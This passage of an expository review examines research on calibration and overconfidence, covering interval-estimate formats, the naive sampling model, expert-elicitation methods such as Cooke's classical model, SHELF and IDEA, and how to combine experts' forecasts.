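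The participants may have relied on cues that work poorly among the largest cities, as Hoffrage's students in Salzburg did. Seattle, for example, is more famous than San Jose but has fewer people within its city limits. The scores cannot show whether it was rational to trust such cues, which is the point in dispute.

Dorst compared the results with three models. The first, in which everyone is perfectly rational, predicted substantial miscalibration, but the participants' accuracy rose less with their confidence than the model predicted. Dorst concluded that, if the model describes the test correctly, the participants fell well short of perfect rationality, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

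Adding random error to the rational confidence brought the predictions generally close to the data. The best fit required errors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, on a scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. This was the largest value Dorst allowed, so larger errors might have fitted better. People with errors this large are rational only on average, and their confidence in any particular answer may be far from what their evidence supports.

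Both models also treated the questions in a test as independent, which made the observed hit rates very hard to reproduce. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had a hit rate of 51.5% or lower, while the real hit rate on the hard questions was 45.2%. Dorst therefore tried a third model in which a whole test can be misleading, so that someone whose evidence is wrong about one city tends to be wrong about others too. This model fitted well with errors of only 15 points, close to the 14 points that Juslin and colleagues estimated for reporting errors in Uppsala.

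However, Dorst thought of applying the third model only after seeing the results, and he advised readers to take the comparison with "several grains of salt". He presented the whole study as a demonstration of a method, not a proper test of whether people are rational. The method is useful because it gives researchers a more suitable standard than perfect calibration. But a good fit shows only that rational people with misleading evidence could have given these answers, and so could people who trusted their cues too much.

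### Objections to the argument

Dorst himself raises some doubts about deference. Some philosophers think the same evidence can justify more than one level of confidence. If so, a researcher need not adopt the 80% that is rational for the person answering, since a more cautious researcher might reasonably settle on 70%. Deference can also fail if rational people can be unsure how confident they should be given their evidence. Dorst leaves open whether calibration studies can support conclusions about rationality on these views. If they can't, defenders of human rationality gain little, because the studies couldn't show that people are rational either.

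Dorst also suggests that the argument may extend to interval estimates. Giving a 90% interval amounts to claiming with 95% confidence that the true value is above the lower end, and with 95% confidence that it is below the upper end. If only 75% of such claims are true on a hard test, the intervals will miss half the time, because the true value cannot lie beyond both ends at once. This explanation works only if the test was harder than people could have expected. It is less convincing when people keep giving intervals that are too narrow after seeing how often their intervals miss.

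A commenter on Dorst's online post about interval estimates, *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, accepted that the evidence does not straightforwardly show irrationality, but was not convinced that Dorst had given strong grounds for calling people's answers rational. The same objection applies to the study of cities.

### Why calibration records are still useful

If the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when she says she is 99% sure a patient will recover, and nothing important has changed, a patient given that forecast should put the chance of recovery at about 75%. The patient does not need to know whether the surgeon reasons well, because the correction is the same whether her overconfidence comes from an outdated textbook or a habit of exaggeration, provided the cause persists.

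Correcting a forecaster's probabilities makes them worse when the apparent miscalibration came from a single piece of luck. Suppose someone draws one coin from the urn, gives 60% to heads on each of ten tosses, and sees heads every time. Raising the forecast for the next coin to 100% would be a mistake, because all ten results came from the same draw. A track record is informative only if it contains many separate chances to be wrong, so a set of AI forecasts that all depend on the same development is weak evidence of calibration.

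Such corrections also have a mathematical limit. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved that no single rule can replace every stated 80% with 70%, and adjust other values in the same way, if both the original and the corrected numbers must obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. The rule gives all ten the same corrected probability, and these must add up to 100%, so each stays at 10%. The combined probability of any eight outcomes must therefore stay at 80%.

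A correction can depend on what the forecast is about. For a forecaster who predicts rain too often, an 80% chance of rain can be corrected to 70%, and the matching 20% chance of dry weather to 30%. A single correction rule for all subjects is also possible if the original numbers were not consistent probabilities. Kadane and Fischhoff say calibration studies rarely check whether the numbers are consistent.

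In practice, correcting someone's estimates based on their past calibration also requires that the conditions match. Someone who was overconfident on hard questions may be underconfident on easy ones, and lowering their confidence on the easy ones would make their calibration worse. Kadane and Fischhoff therefore recommend getting better-calibrated answers in the first place, by giving people prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives to state their uncertainty honestly.

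## How response format changes measured confidence

The form of a question can change how overconfident people appear, even when they draw on the same knowledge. People often give fairly realistic probabilities for claims such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants", but the ranges they give for Burma's population are usually far too narrow.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson compared these formats in 1999, and Klayman and colleagues found a similar difference the same year. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) summarises the pattern as overconfidence that is close to zero in the half-range format, slight in the full-range format and extreme when people produce intervals. Often only about 40% of the true values fall inside ranges that people are supposedly 100% sure of.

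The same people can be well calibrated in one format and overconfident in another within minutes. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013), 183 people viewed displays of mixed objects for four seconds at a time, as often as they wished. They then chose the most common type of object, stated their confidence in that choice, and gave an 80% interval for the total number of objects. Their confidence in their choices averaged 69%, and 72% of the choices were right, but their 80% intervals contained the true total only 52% of the time.

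In a second experiment, with 220 new people, the researchers fixed the number of viewings:

| Viewings | Mean confidence in choice | Choices correct | 80% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7% | 61.0% | 40.6% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 71.7% | 41.3% |
| 8 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 36.8% |

All three groups were slightly underconfident about their choices and very overconfident in their intervals. Counting all the objects may be harder than spotting the most common type, but people should give wider intervals for quantities they find hard to judge.

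### One range or two limits

In 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. People estimated quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. In one format, they gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. In the other, they answered separate questions for the lower and upper limits, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Dorst and the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern report in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that the ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time and the pairs of separate limits 57%.

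Soll and Klayman showed that random error can account for some of this overconfidence. Making an interval too narrow lowers its chance of containing the truth by more than making it too wide by the same amount raises it. Suppose a person's best guesses miss the truth by normally distributed amounts, and half of their 80% intervals are 50% too narrow while the other half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones will contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of about 71%, even though the average width is right.

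The main cause, however, was that people's intervals were consistently too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as good calibration required. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval narrowed to 40% of its proper width would contain the truth 39% of the time, which is the rate Soll and Klayman observed for ranges. Asking for two limits raised the rate to 57%, still well below the 80% target. That rate corresponds to intervals a little over 60% as wide as they should be.

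Soll and Klayman suggested that people who consider each limit separately search their memory twice and find more varied evidence. Consistent with this idea, Teigen and Jørgensen ran a 2005 experiment in which they asked some people only for a lower limit and others only for an upper one. Combining the two groups' answers produced wider intervals than those of people who gave both limits.

### The naive sampling model

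Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, offer a more exact explanation. In their naive sampling model, people accurately report the few cases they remember but naively assume that this small sample looks like the population it came from.

Hansson and colleagues illustrate the model with Burma. The person recalls that Burma is in Asia, which makes Asian countries the reference class, and then recalls the populations of perhaps four others. If asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million inhabitants, the person reports the share of the recalled populations that fall in that range, such as 25% if one of the four does. If asked for a 50% interval, the person gives the range that covers the middle half of the recalled populations.

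The first method uses the share of recalled countries that fall in a fixed range. If those countries are a random sample, the share is right on average, however few the person recalls, because errors in either direction tend to cancel over many questions. The second method uses the recalled countries to set an interval, and these intervals consistently contain the truth less often than they should. A small sample usually misses the largest and smallest countries, so its spread is too small. It may also contain mostly large or mostly small countries, which puts the interval in the wrong place. Hansson and colleagues estimate that with four recalled cases, a 50% interval would contain the truth only about 34% of the time.

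A simple calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a person recalls *n* values and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. If the recalled values and the unknown one are all random draws from the same population, without ties, each of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. The unknown value therefore has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest. In all other cases it lies inside the range, so

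*P*(inside) = 1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

This gives the following rates, whatever the shape of the population:

| Cases recalled | Average share of the population inside their range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 19 | 90% |
| 39 | 95% |

Someone who recalls four cases and gives their full range will be right 60% of the time, and would need 19 cases to be right 90% of the time. A person who follows the model trims the range slightly when asked for a 90% interval. With four cases from an evenly spread population, they will then be right 54% of the time, which is close to what researchers usually find for 90% intervals.

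Hansson and colleagues simulated the model with 188 countries, using the continent as the only cue. With three recalled countries, intervals meant to be 100% certain contained the target about half of the time, as the formula predicts. When the program used a fresh sample to estimate the probability that the same intervals contained the target, the estimates were close to the actual rates.

They then tested 40 students. Twenty produced intervals for randomly chosen countries, so the results can't be explained by someone having picked surprising questions. Each of the other 20 judged how likely one producer's intervals were to contain the true values. The producers were significantly more overconfident than the judges, whose overconfidence averaged about 10 percentage points. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the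 producers.

The model had predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have recalled many of the same countries. A judge who recalls exactly the same cases as the person who produced an interval will find it just as convincing.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found more support for the model in four experiments on best guesses. Their data fitted better with the idea that people recall a few cases when asked, within the limits of short-term memory, than with the idea that they have already formed a picture of the whole distribution. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when questioned, to be the least likely.

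According to *Overconfidence over the Lifespan*, experts make more accurate predictions than novices but also give narrower intervals, so the two groups are often about equally overprecise. A limit on short-term memory could explain this, because an expert may know hundreds of relevant cases but still think of only a handful at a time.

### Judging a range that someone else proposes

If the model is right, an interviewer can avoid much of the problem by proposing a range and asking how likely it is to contain the truth. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in two experiments that this almost eliminated the overconfidence people showed when they produced the same intervals themselves. They also had success with adjusting a proposed interval until the person gave it the desired probability. Surveys about AI involve a related choice, since they can fix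 a year and ask for a probability or fix a probability and ask for a year.

The proposed range should not come from the expert who will judge it, because the model predicts no improvement if the expert judges the range using the same few cases that produced it.

### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts choose their own confidence level. An expert gives the lowest and highest realistic values and a best guess, then states how likely it is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. In the older three-point question, the interviewer sets the confidence level in advance, such as 80%.

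The researchers tested the four-step question in three studies, each with 21 to 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or the size of marine animal populations. Across the studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points. That is much better than most earlier results, but those came from different people answering different questions. In the two studies where the four-step question did better than the three-point one, the advantage was 0.61 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or negligible.

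Because experts choose different confidence levels, analysts have to convert their intervals to a common level before comparing them. They often do this by stretching each side of the interval in proportion to the confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 50 and she is 60% sure that the true value lies between 40 and 70, her 80% interval becomes about 37 to 77, which is a third wider. But if her beliefs follow a bell curve, the interval should be about 52% wider, so proportional stretching can itself leave intervals too narrow.

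Several procedures for questioning groups of experts use the four-step question, partly in the hope that thinking about extremes first will improve the best guess. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this in three experiments with 550 people, who estimated percentages and gave their best guess either first or last. Average errors were 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points smaller when the best guess came last, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of nine tests. The order did not affect how well calibrated the intervals were, so any calibration benefit of the four-step question probably comes from letting people rate their own interval.

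Asking for intervals at a lower confidence level can also help. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were well calibrated and 50% intervals were too wide. Widening every interval by the same factor would have made the 50% intervals worse. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives a similar impression of the research in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog. He doubts that any mathematical correction works consistently, but thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot.

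### Spreading probability over bins

In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed another method, in which researchers divide the whole range of possible answers into bins and ask people for the probability that the truth lies in each one. Suppose someone estimating a percentage gives 8% to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. The last three bins together hold 92%, so a researcher can calculate that the person's 90% interval is slightly narrower than 51 to 80.

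Intervals calculated this way were wider than the intervals people gave directly, and they contained the truth more often. In some tests, overprecision disappeared. One explanation is that the bins make people consider outcomes they would otherwise overlook. But people may also feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, even those they consider impossible.

In *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2022) tried to separate these explanations in ten preregistered experiments. Participants made a prediction, and some also filled in bins. The researchers then measured everyone's confidence in the prediction in the same way. They expected the bins to make people less confident.

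In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average, they thought their prediction had a 60.5% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 37.7% of predictions were that close. Fans who had also divided probability among bins of possible scores gave chances about 4 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. In another experiment, with 1,816 people, the increase was similar whether participants filled in the bins before or after making their prediction. Across the ten experiments, filling in bins usually raised confidence, though it sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons think that spreading probability over the outcomes tends to reinforce what people already believe.

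They also confirmed in most of their comparisons that bins lead to wider intervals. The method can therefore give an organiser better ranges without making the experts less sure of their best guesses. But if the intervals are wider because experts feel that every bin needs some probability, the result will depend on how the organiser draws the bins.

*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a method in which people make a series of relative choices on a computer instead of stating values directly. The computer works out the range of values that their choices have not ruled out. Four experiments in the paper compared this method with eight others that asked for direct estimates. The method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses.

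### Whether narrow intervals are irrational

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people who give narrow intervals are not reporting what they believe. In conversation, a host who says "around 10" guests are coming is more helpful than one who says "between 3 and 30", though the second is more likely to be right. When a researcher asks for a 90% interval, people follow the same habit and give an informative guess.

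This would explain why asking for two limits helps. A narrow range seems more informative than a wide one because it rules out more possibilities. But when people are asked for a number that is very probably below the population of the United Kingdom, 60 million is no more informative an answer than 50 million.

Dorst and Mandelkern also cite a study in which people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the truth. The average estimate was about six. This is a problem for the simplest version of the naive sampling model, because people who fully trusted their small samples would have said nine. The students in Konstanz were similarly more cautious about their total scores than about their single answers.

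As further evidence, they report that people give intervals of about the same width whatever confidence level the researcher requests. In one study, 99% intervals were no wider than 75% intervals. But in Hansson and colleagues' experiment, people gave wider intervals when asked for more certainty.

Even if the explanation is right, someone who gives a 60% interval when asked for a 90% one has made a mistake. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people misunderstand the question but consider the underlying habit sensible. They also point out that studies rarely give people a good reason to abandon it. Paying people whenever their interval contains the truth encourages absurdly wide answers, while paying them for getting exactly nine out of ten right encourages nine absurdly wide intervals and one that is certain to be wrong.

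Statisticians have a proper scoring rule for intervals that would make a better reward. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the interval misses the truth. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds one point to the penalty but removes 20 if the truth lies above the limit, so it lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of the truth lying there is more than 5%. The same is true of lowering the lower limit, so someone minimizing the expected penalty will leave a 5% chance on each side.

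Proper scoring rules also exist for bins, and Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, used one to pay participants. In their first experiment, 594 people used bins to judge matters such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. The researchers drew the cities at random. Participants had no financial reason to prefer a narrow answer, but they still overestimated the chance that the truth lay in their favoured bins by an average of 10 percentage points. The bonuses averaged only 55 cents, so a habitual preference for informative answers may still have played a part, but it is unlikely to explain all overprecision.

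A third experiment, with 960 people, shows where their judgments went wrong. The researchers divided each topic into five categories, such as commutes of 15 to 29 minutes. One group estimated what share of cases fell in the most common category, whichever it was. The other group picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it.

| Estimate | Mean answer | Correct figure |
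|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance that a random case falls in the chosen category | 41.0% | 28.0% |

The first group was almost exactly right on average. The second group hardly allowed for the chance that they had picked the wrong category. Suppose a person thinks the most common category contains 42% of commuters but is only 60% sure which category that is. If the category they pick would contain 15% of commuters when it isn't the most common, their estimate for it should be 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 15%, or about 31%.

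Participants were partly aware of their ignorance. Those who reported little confidence in their choice of category gave lower probabilities, as they should. But those who felt very confident gave higher probabilities than the first group's estimates of the largest share. This can't be justified, because even being certain which category is most common doesn't increase the number of people in it.

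In an early study of interval estimates, Alpert and Raiffa urged people to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to set their limits farther apart. Soll and colleagues' results suggest that giving people information may help more than urging them to widen their intervals. When participants in the first experiment were told the median for each city, overconfidence fell from about 11 percentage points to 8. The medians did not change how widely participants spread their probabilities, but helped them center those probabilities more accurately.

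## Testing experts and combining their estimates

Some experts will answer even a well-designed question much better than others. An organiser who has collected ten estimates has to decide how far to trust each one and how to combine them into one. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, complain that expert committees usually ask the public to trust their credentials, because nobody has checked their earlier estimates.

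### Which experts are well calibrated

American weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon learn, usually with no doubt, whether they were right.

Bridge players also get feedback within minutes. Before playing a hand, they settle on a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked players how likely each contract was to succeed. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Both groups get the same prompt feedback, so it can't fully explain why the experts were better calibrated. Experts may pay more attention to the odds, and people who judge the odds badly may never become experts.

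Knowing a subject well does not guarantee calibrated estimates. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, doctors estimated the chance that patients with coughs had pneumonia. Fewer than 20% of the patients given a probability of nearly 90% had it. Caution may explain some of the overestimation, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 political experts over many years and found them overconfident too. Their forecasts often took years to resolve, and experts who had been wrong could say that they had been nearly right or had only misjudged the timing.

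Training can supply some of the missing feedback. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The gain carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A shorter course of three sessions had a similar effect. A single practice round before an elicitation is therefore worthwhile, especially if the practice questions have the same form as the real ones.

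Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024) cites an experiment in which feedback on a forecasting task reduced overconfidence even after the feedback stopped. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year tournament on world events. The training covered general forecasting skills as well as calibration, so calibration practice may account for only part of the gain.

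### Cooke's classical model

After training experts, an organiser still has to work out which ones to rely on. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for doing this, which Cooke named the classical model. Analysts have since used it in fields such as volcanology, public health and investment banking.

Each expert answers target questions, which are the ones the organiser needs answered, and seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. The expert doesn't know the seed answers and can't easily look them up.

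For every quantity, the expert gives three values, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, with these results:

| Where the true value falls | Expected share | Expected number out of 10 | Actual number |
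|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 45% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 45% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 5% | 0.5 | 3 |

The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst first measures how far the actual shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*:

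*D* = sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

Here *D* = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751. The analyst multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions to get 15.0. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's score is the probability of a value of 15.0 or more under that distribution, which is about 0.002.

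The approximation is rough with only ten questions. A simpler check is to count how many true values fall outside the expert's 90% intervals. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing at least three out of ten and a 1% chance of missing at least four. This expert missed six, and the chance of a well-calibrated expert missing at least that many is about 0.015%.

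An expert could do well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for more concentrated estimates. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all the experts' values, and the true value where there is one, with a margin of 10% at each end. The simplest version treats every value in this range as equally likely at the start. If *p* is the probability the expert's quantiles give to a bin and *r* is the bin's share of the range, the score for the question is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four bins. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

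The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero. In this invented panel, the cut-off is 0.05 and the third expert is the one from the table above:

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
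| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest intervals but would have a weight below 1% even without the cut-off. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands, so narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration. The cut-off also makes the weighting a proper scoring rule when there are many seed questions, which encourages experts to answer honestly. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions.

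With global weights, each expert keeps the same weight on every question, while item weights give experts less influence on questions where their own intervals are unusually wide.

The final step is to average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the quantiles instead can give a very different answer. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one's 90% interval runs from 10 to 20 and the other's from 30 to 40. Averaging the distributions gives a 90% interval from just above 10 to just below 40, which reflects their disagreement. Averaging the endpoints gives 20 to 30, a range to which neither expert gave more than a 5% chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging quantiles made predictions worse, more so with equal weights than with performance weights.

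An expert's statistical accuracy score depends partly on the length of the test. If 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the true values fall in the four bins, the expert scores 0.83 on a test of 10 questions but only 0.03 on a test of 100, because a longer test is better at detecting small faults. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests of the same length. Even if everyone on a panel is perfectly calibrated, their scores will be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so one expert may get several times the weight of another by chance.

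### Performance weights against equal weights

An alternative to performance weighting is to give every expert the same weight, which requires no seed questions. A fair comparison of the two methods has to use questions that the analyst did not use to set the performance weights, because those weights have an advantage on the answers they were fitted to.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen tried this in 2008 by leaving out one seed question at a time, setting the weights on the rest and predicting the missing answer. He found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this method is biased against performance weights. For example, it gives expert B in the panel above the most influence on the questions B answered worst. B's statistical accuracy rises from 0.31 to 0.73 if the analyst leaves out a question on which the true value was above B's 95% quantile, but falls to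 0.27 if the true value was just above B's median.

Leaving out more questions at once reduces this problem. For the 33 applications from 2006 to early 2015 that Colson and Cooke describe, researchers set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible choice of the 80% and averaged the results. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur only about once in a thousand times.

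This is good evidence that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. However, the researchers judged success by the product of statistical accuracy and information, which performance weights are designed to increase. The count of 26 also doesn't show how large the advantage was, and nobody could test the weights on the target questions.

Cooke and colleagues report that using the median of the combined distribution as the best guess improved predictions by 43% with performance weights and by 29% with equal weights, relative to a simpler way of combining the experts. About two thirds of the gain was therefore available without testing anyone. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, likewise conclude that equal weights often do well for best guesses, but that performance weights are better when the organiser needs to know how uncertain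 the estimate is. They acknowledge that some specialists reject the classical model altogether.

### Seed questions are a sample too

The weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chooses. An analyst who prefers surprising facts will make the experts look overconfident, just as quiz-writers did with the people who answered their questions.

In another invented example, the 90% intervals of one expert, D, contain the truth for 90% of the quantities in the field. Those of a second expert, E, are much wider and contain it for 98%. D is better calibrated and more informative, so D should have more weight. The table shows typical results on ten seed questions drawn at random from the field, and on ten that include four of the values that surprised D:

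| Seed questions | Expert | True values in the four bins | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | D | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Random | E | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Surprising | D | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Surprising | E | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.7 |

D gets more than twice E's weight on the random questions, but E gets more than three times D's weight on the surprising ones, although neither expert has changed. A set without any surprises would also be misleading, because it would give too much weight to experts whose intervals are too narrow.

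Colson and Cooke advise against using general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, to test experts. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the target questions, with answers that nobody knows yet. If the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, the organiser could ask about recent years just before the official figures appear. The next best choices are unpublished past figures on the same subject and future figures on a neighbouring one. Past figures on a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

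Sometimes experts can be tested only on a neighbouring subject. One study concerned the effect of a parasite on a species of oyster in which it was new, so there were no data. The analysts tested the experts with questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species. Hanea and Nane write that nobody yet knows how well experts carry their knowledge over to neighbouring subjects.

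They also recommend asking seed and target questions in exactly the same format. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how closely two quantities were related. A test of one skill can therefore rank experts in the wrong order for another.

### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

If some people are overconfident about everything, an organiser could identify them with almost any test, and the choice of seed questions would matter less. Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is a general trait.

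Overconfidence scores depend on how well people do, so someone who is bad at arithmetic may overestimate an arithmetic score without being overconfident in general. Binnendyk and Pennycook therefore designed a task that gives people little basis for judging their success. Participants see ten blurred images for a fraction of a second each, choose between two descriptions of each image, and then estimate how far above chance they scored. Their estimates did not rise with their actual scores, so people who gave high estimates apparently had some other reason to feel confident.

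In Binnendyk and Pennycook's first study, with 302 people, these estimates correlated with overconfidence on a numeracy test (0.25) and a reasoning test (0.18). The estimates also predicted belief in conspiracy theories (0.34). These results suggest a weak general tendency. Binnendyk and Pennycook also cite a 2023 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which covered geography, history, literature and science and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.59 among overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

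Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, were more sceptical. They asked 381 baseball fans to predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. A correlation of 0.12 means that overestimation on one task accounts for less than 2% of the variation in overestimation on another. When 138 of the participants took the tests again ten months later, the correlations with their earlier overconfidence ranged from 0.17 to 0.46.

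Overprecision seemed much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. But the researchers measured it by comparing how widely each participant spread their estimates of other people's scores with the true spread. The true spread on each task is the same for everyone, so the correlation shows only that some people habitually draw wider distributions than others, not that the same people are always badly calibrated.

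Li and colleagues then used four methods to ask 242 people how sure they were of one estimate: a rating scale, a bet, a 90% interval and spreading probability over bins. The average correlation between the answers was only 0.11, compared with 0.46 in a simulation of people with consistent beliefs and similarly noisy answers. A person who looks very sure in one format may therefore look unsure in another.

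The two camps also ran a joint study using tests they had agreed on in advance. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports the results for 942 American adults, who took several new tests on which success was meant to be random. Confidence on one test was robustly related to confidence on the others, and the two teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li and colleagues later suggested that the relationships were strong partly because participants reported their confidence in the same way every time.

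Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, accept that the correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but they find a common core that is stable over short and long periods when they combine many measures. These findings are compatible because a weak general tendency can show up clearly in the average of many tests and still be of little use for predicting one expert's calibration on one subject.

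An organiser should therefore rely on experts' records with similar questions rather than a general test of overconfidence. Such records can be informative. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy in a tournament on world events, and found that they remained almost perfectly calibrated over two years. These forecasters kept answering the same kind of question and learning the results.

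### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The classical model usually combines answers that experts gave separately. Discussion lets experts share evidence and discover that they understood a question differently. But Hanea and Nane warn that a dominant member can sway a group, and that experts may defer to a colleague's reputation. Several procedures are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting these problems.

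In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates and reasons separately, usually anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary, and the experts can then revise their estimates. This continues for several rounds, in the hope that the experts will move toward agreement. If they don't, the organiser can average the final estimates.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, experts meet with a facilitator. Each expert first writes down a private judgment of the quantity, such as a median and quartiles, and the facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves. The experts discuss the differences and then agree on one distribution. To help them agree, the facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard the whole discussion would reasonably believe. The experts can agree on an answer without giving up their own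 opinions, but the result depends heavily on the facilitator's skill.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first study the question and give private estimates, usually with the four-step question, which lets them choose their own confidence level. They then see one another's anonymised estimates and discuss the reasons for the differences, while a facilitator makes sure they consider opposing evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, so nobody has to agree with the group.

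Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in a 2018 study. They randomly assigned 76 people, with varying knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, to eight groups. Working remotely, the participants made estimates of 14 quantities that nobody could yet know, which the researchers later compared with the outcomes. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individual members, and both individual and group estimates improved after the discussion.

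The study supports collecting several opinions and allowing a second round. It is weaker evidence that discussion itself helps, because all eight groups followed the procedure, and people who thought about the questions again without discussing them might also have improved. The 14 quantities concerned one reef over the same period, so some outcomes may have been related.

### Why averages are often underconfident

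The simplest way to combine experts' probabilities for an event is to average them, but the average of well-calibrated forecasts is usually underconfident. Suppose one forecaster always knows whether it will rain and says either 0% or 100%, while another knows only that it rains on half of all days and always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their average is 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day, so it always rains when the average is 75%. In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that averaging different calibrated forecasts always produces an uncalibrated one.

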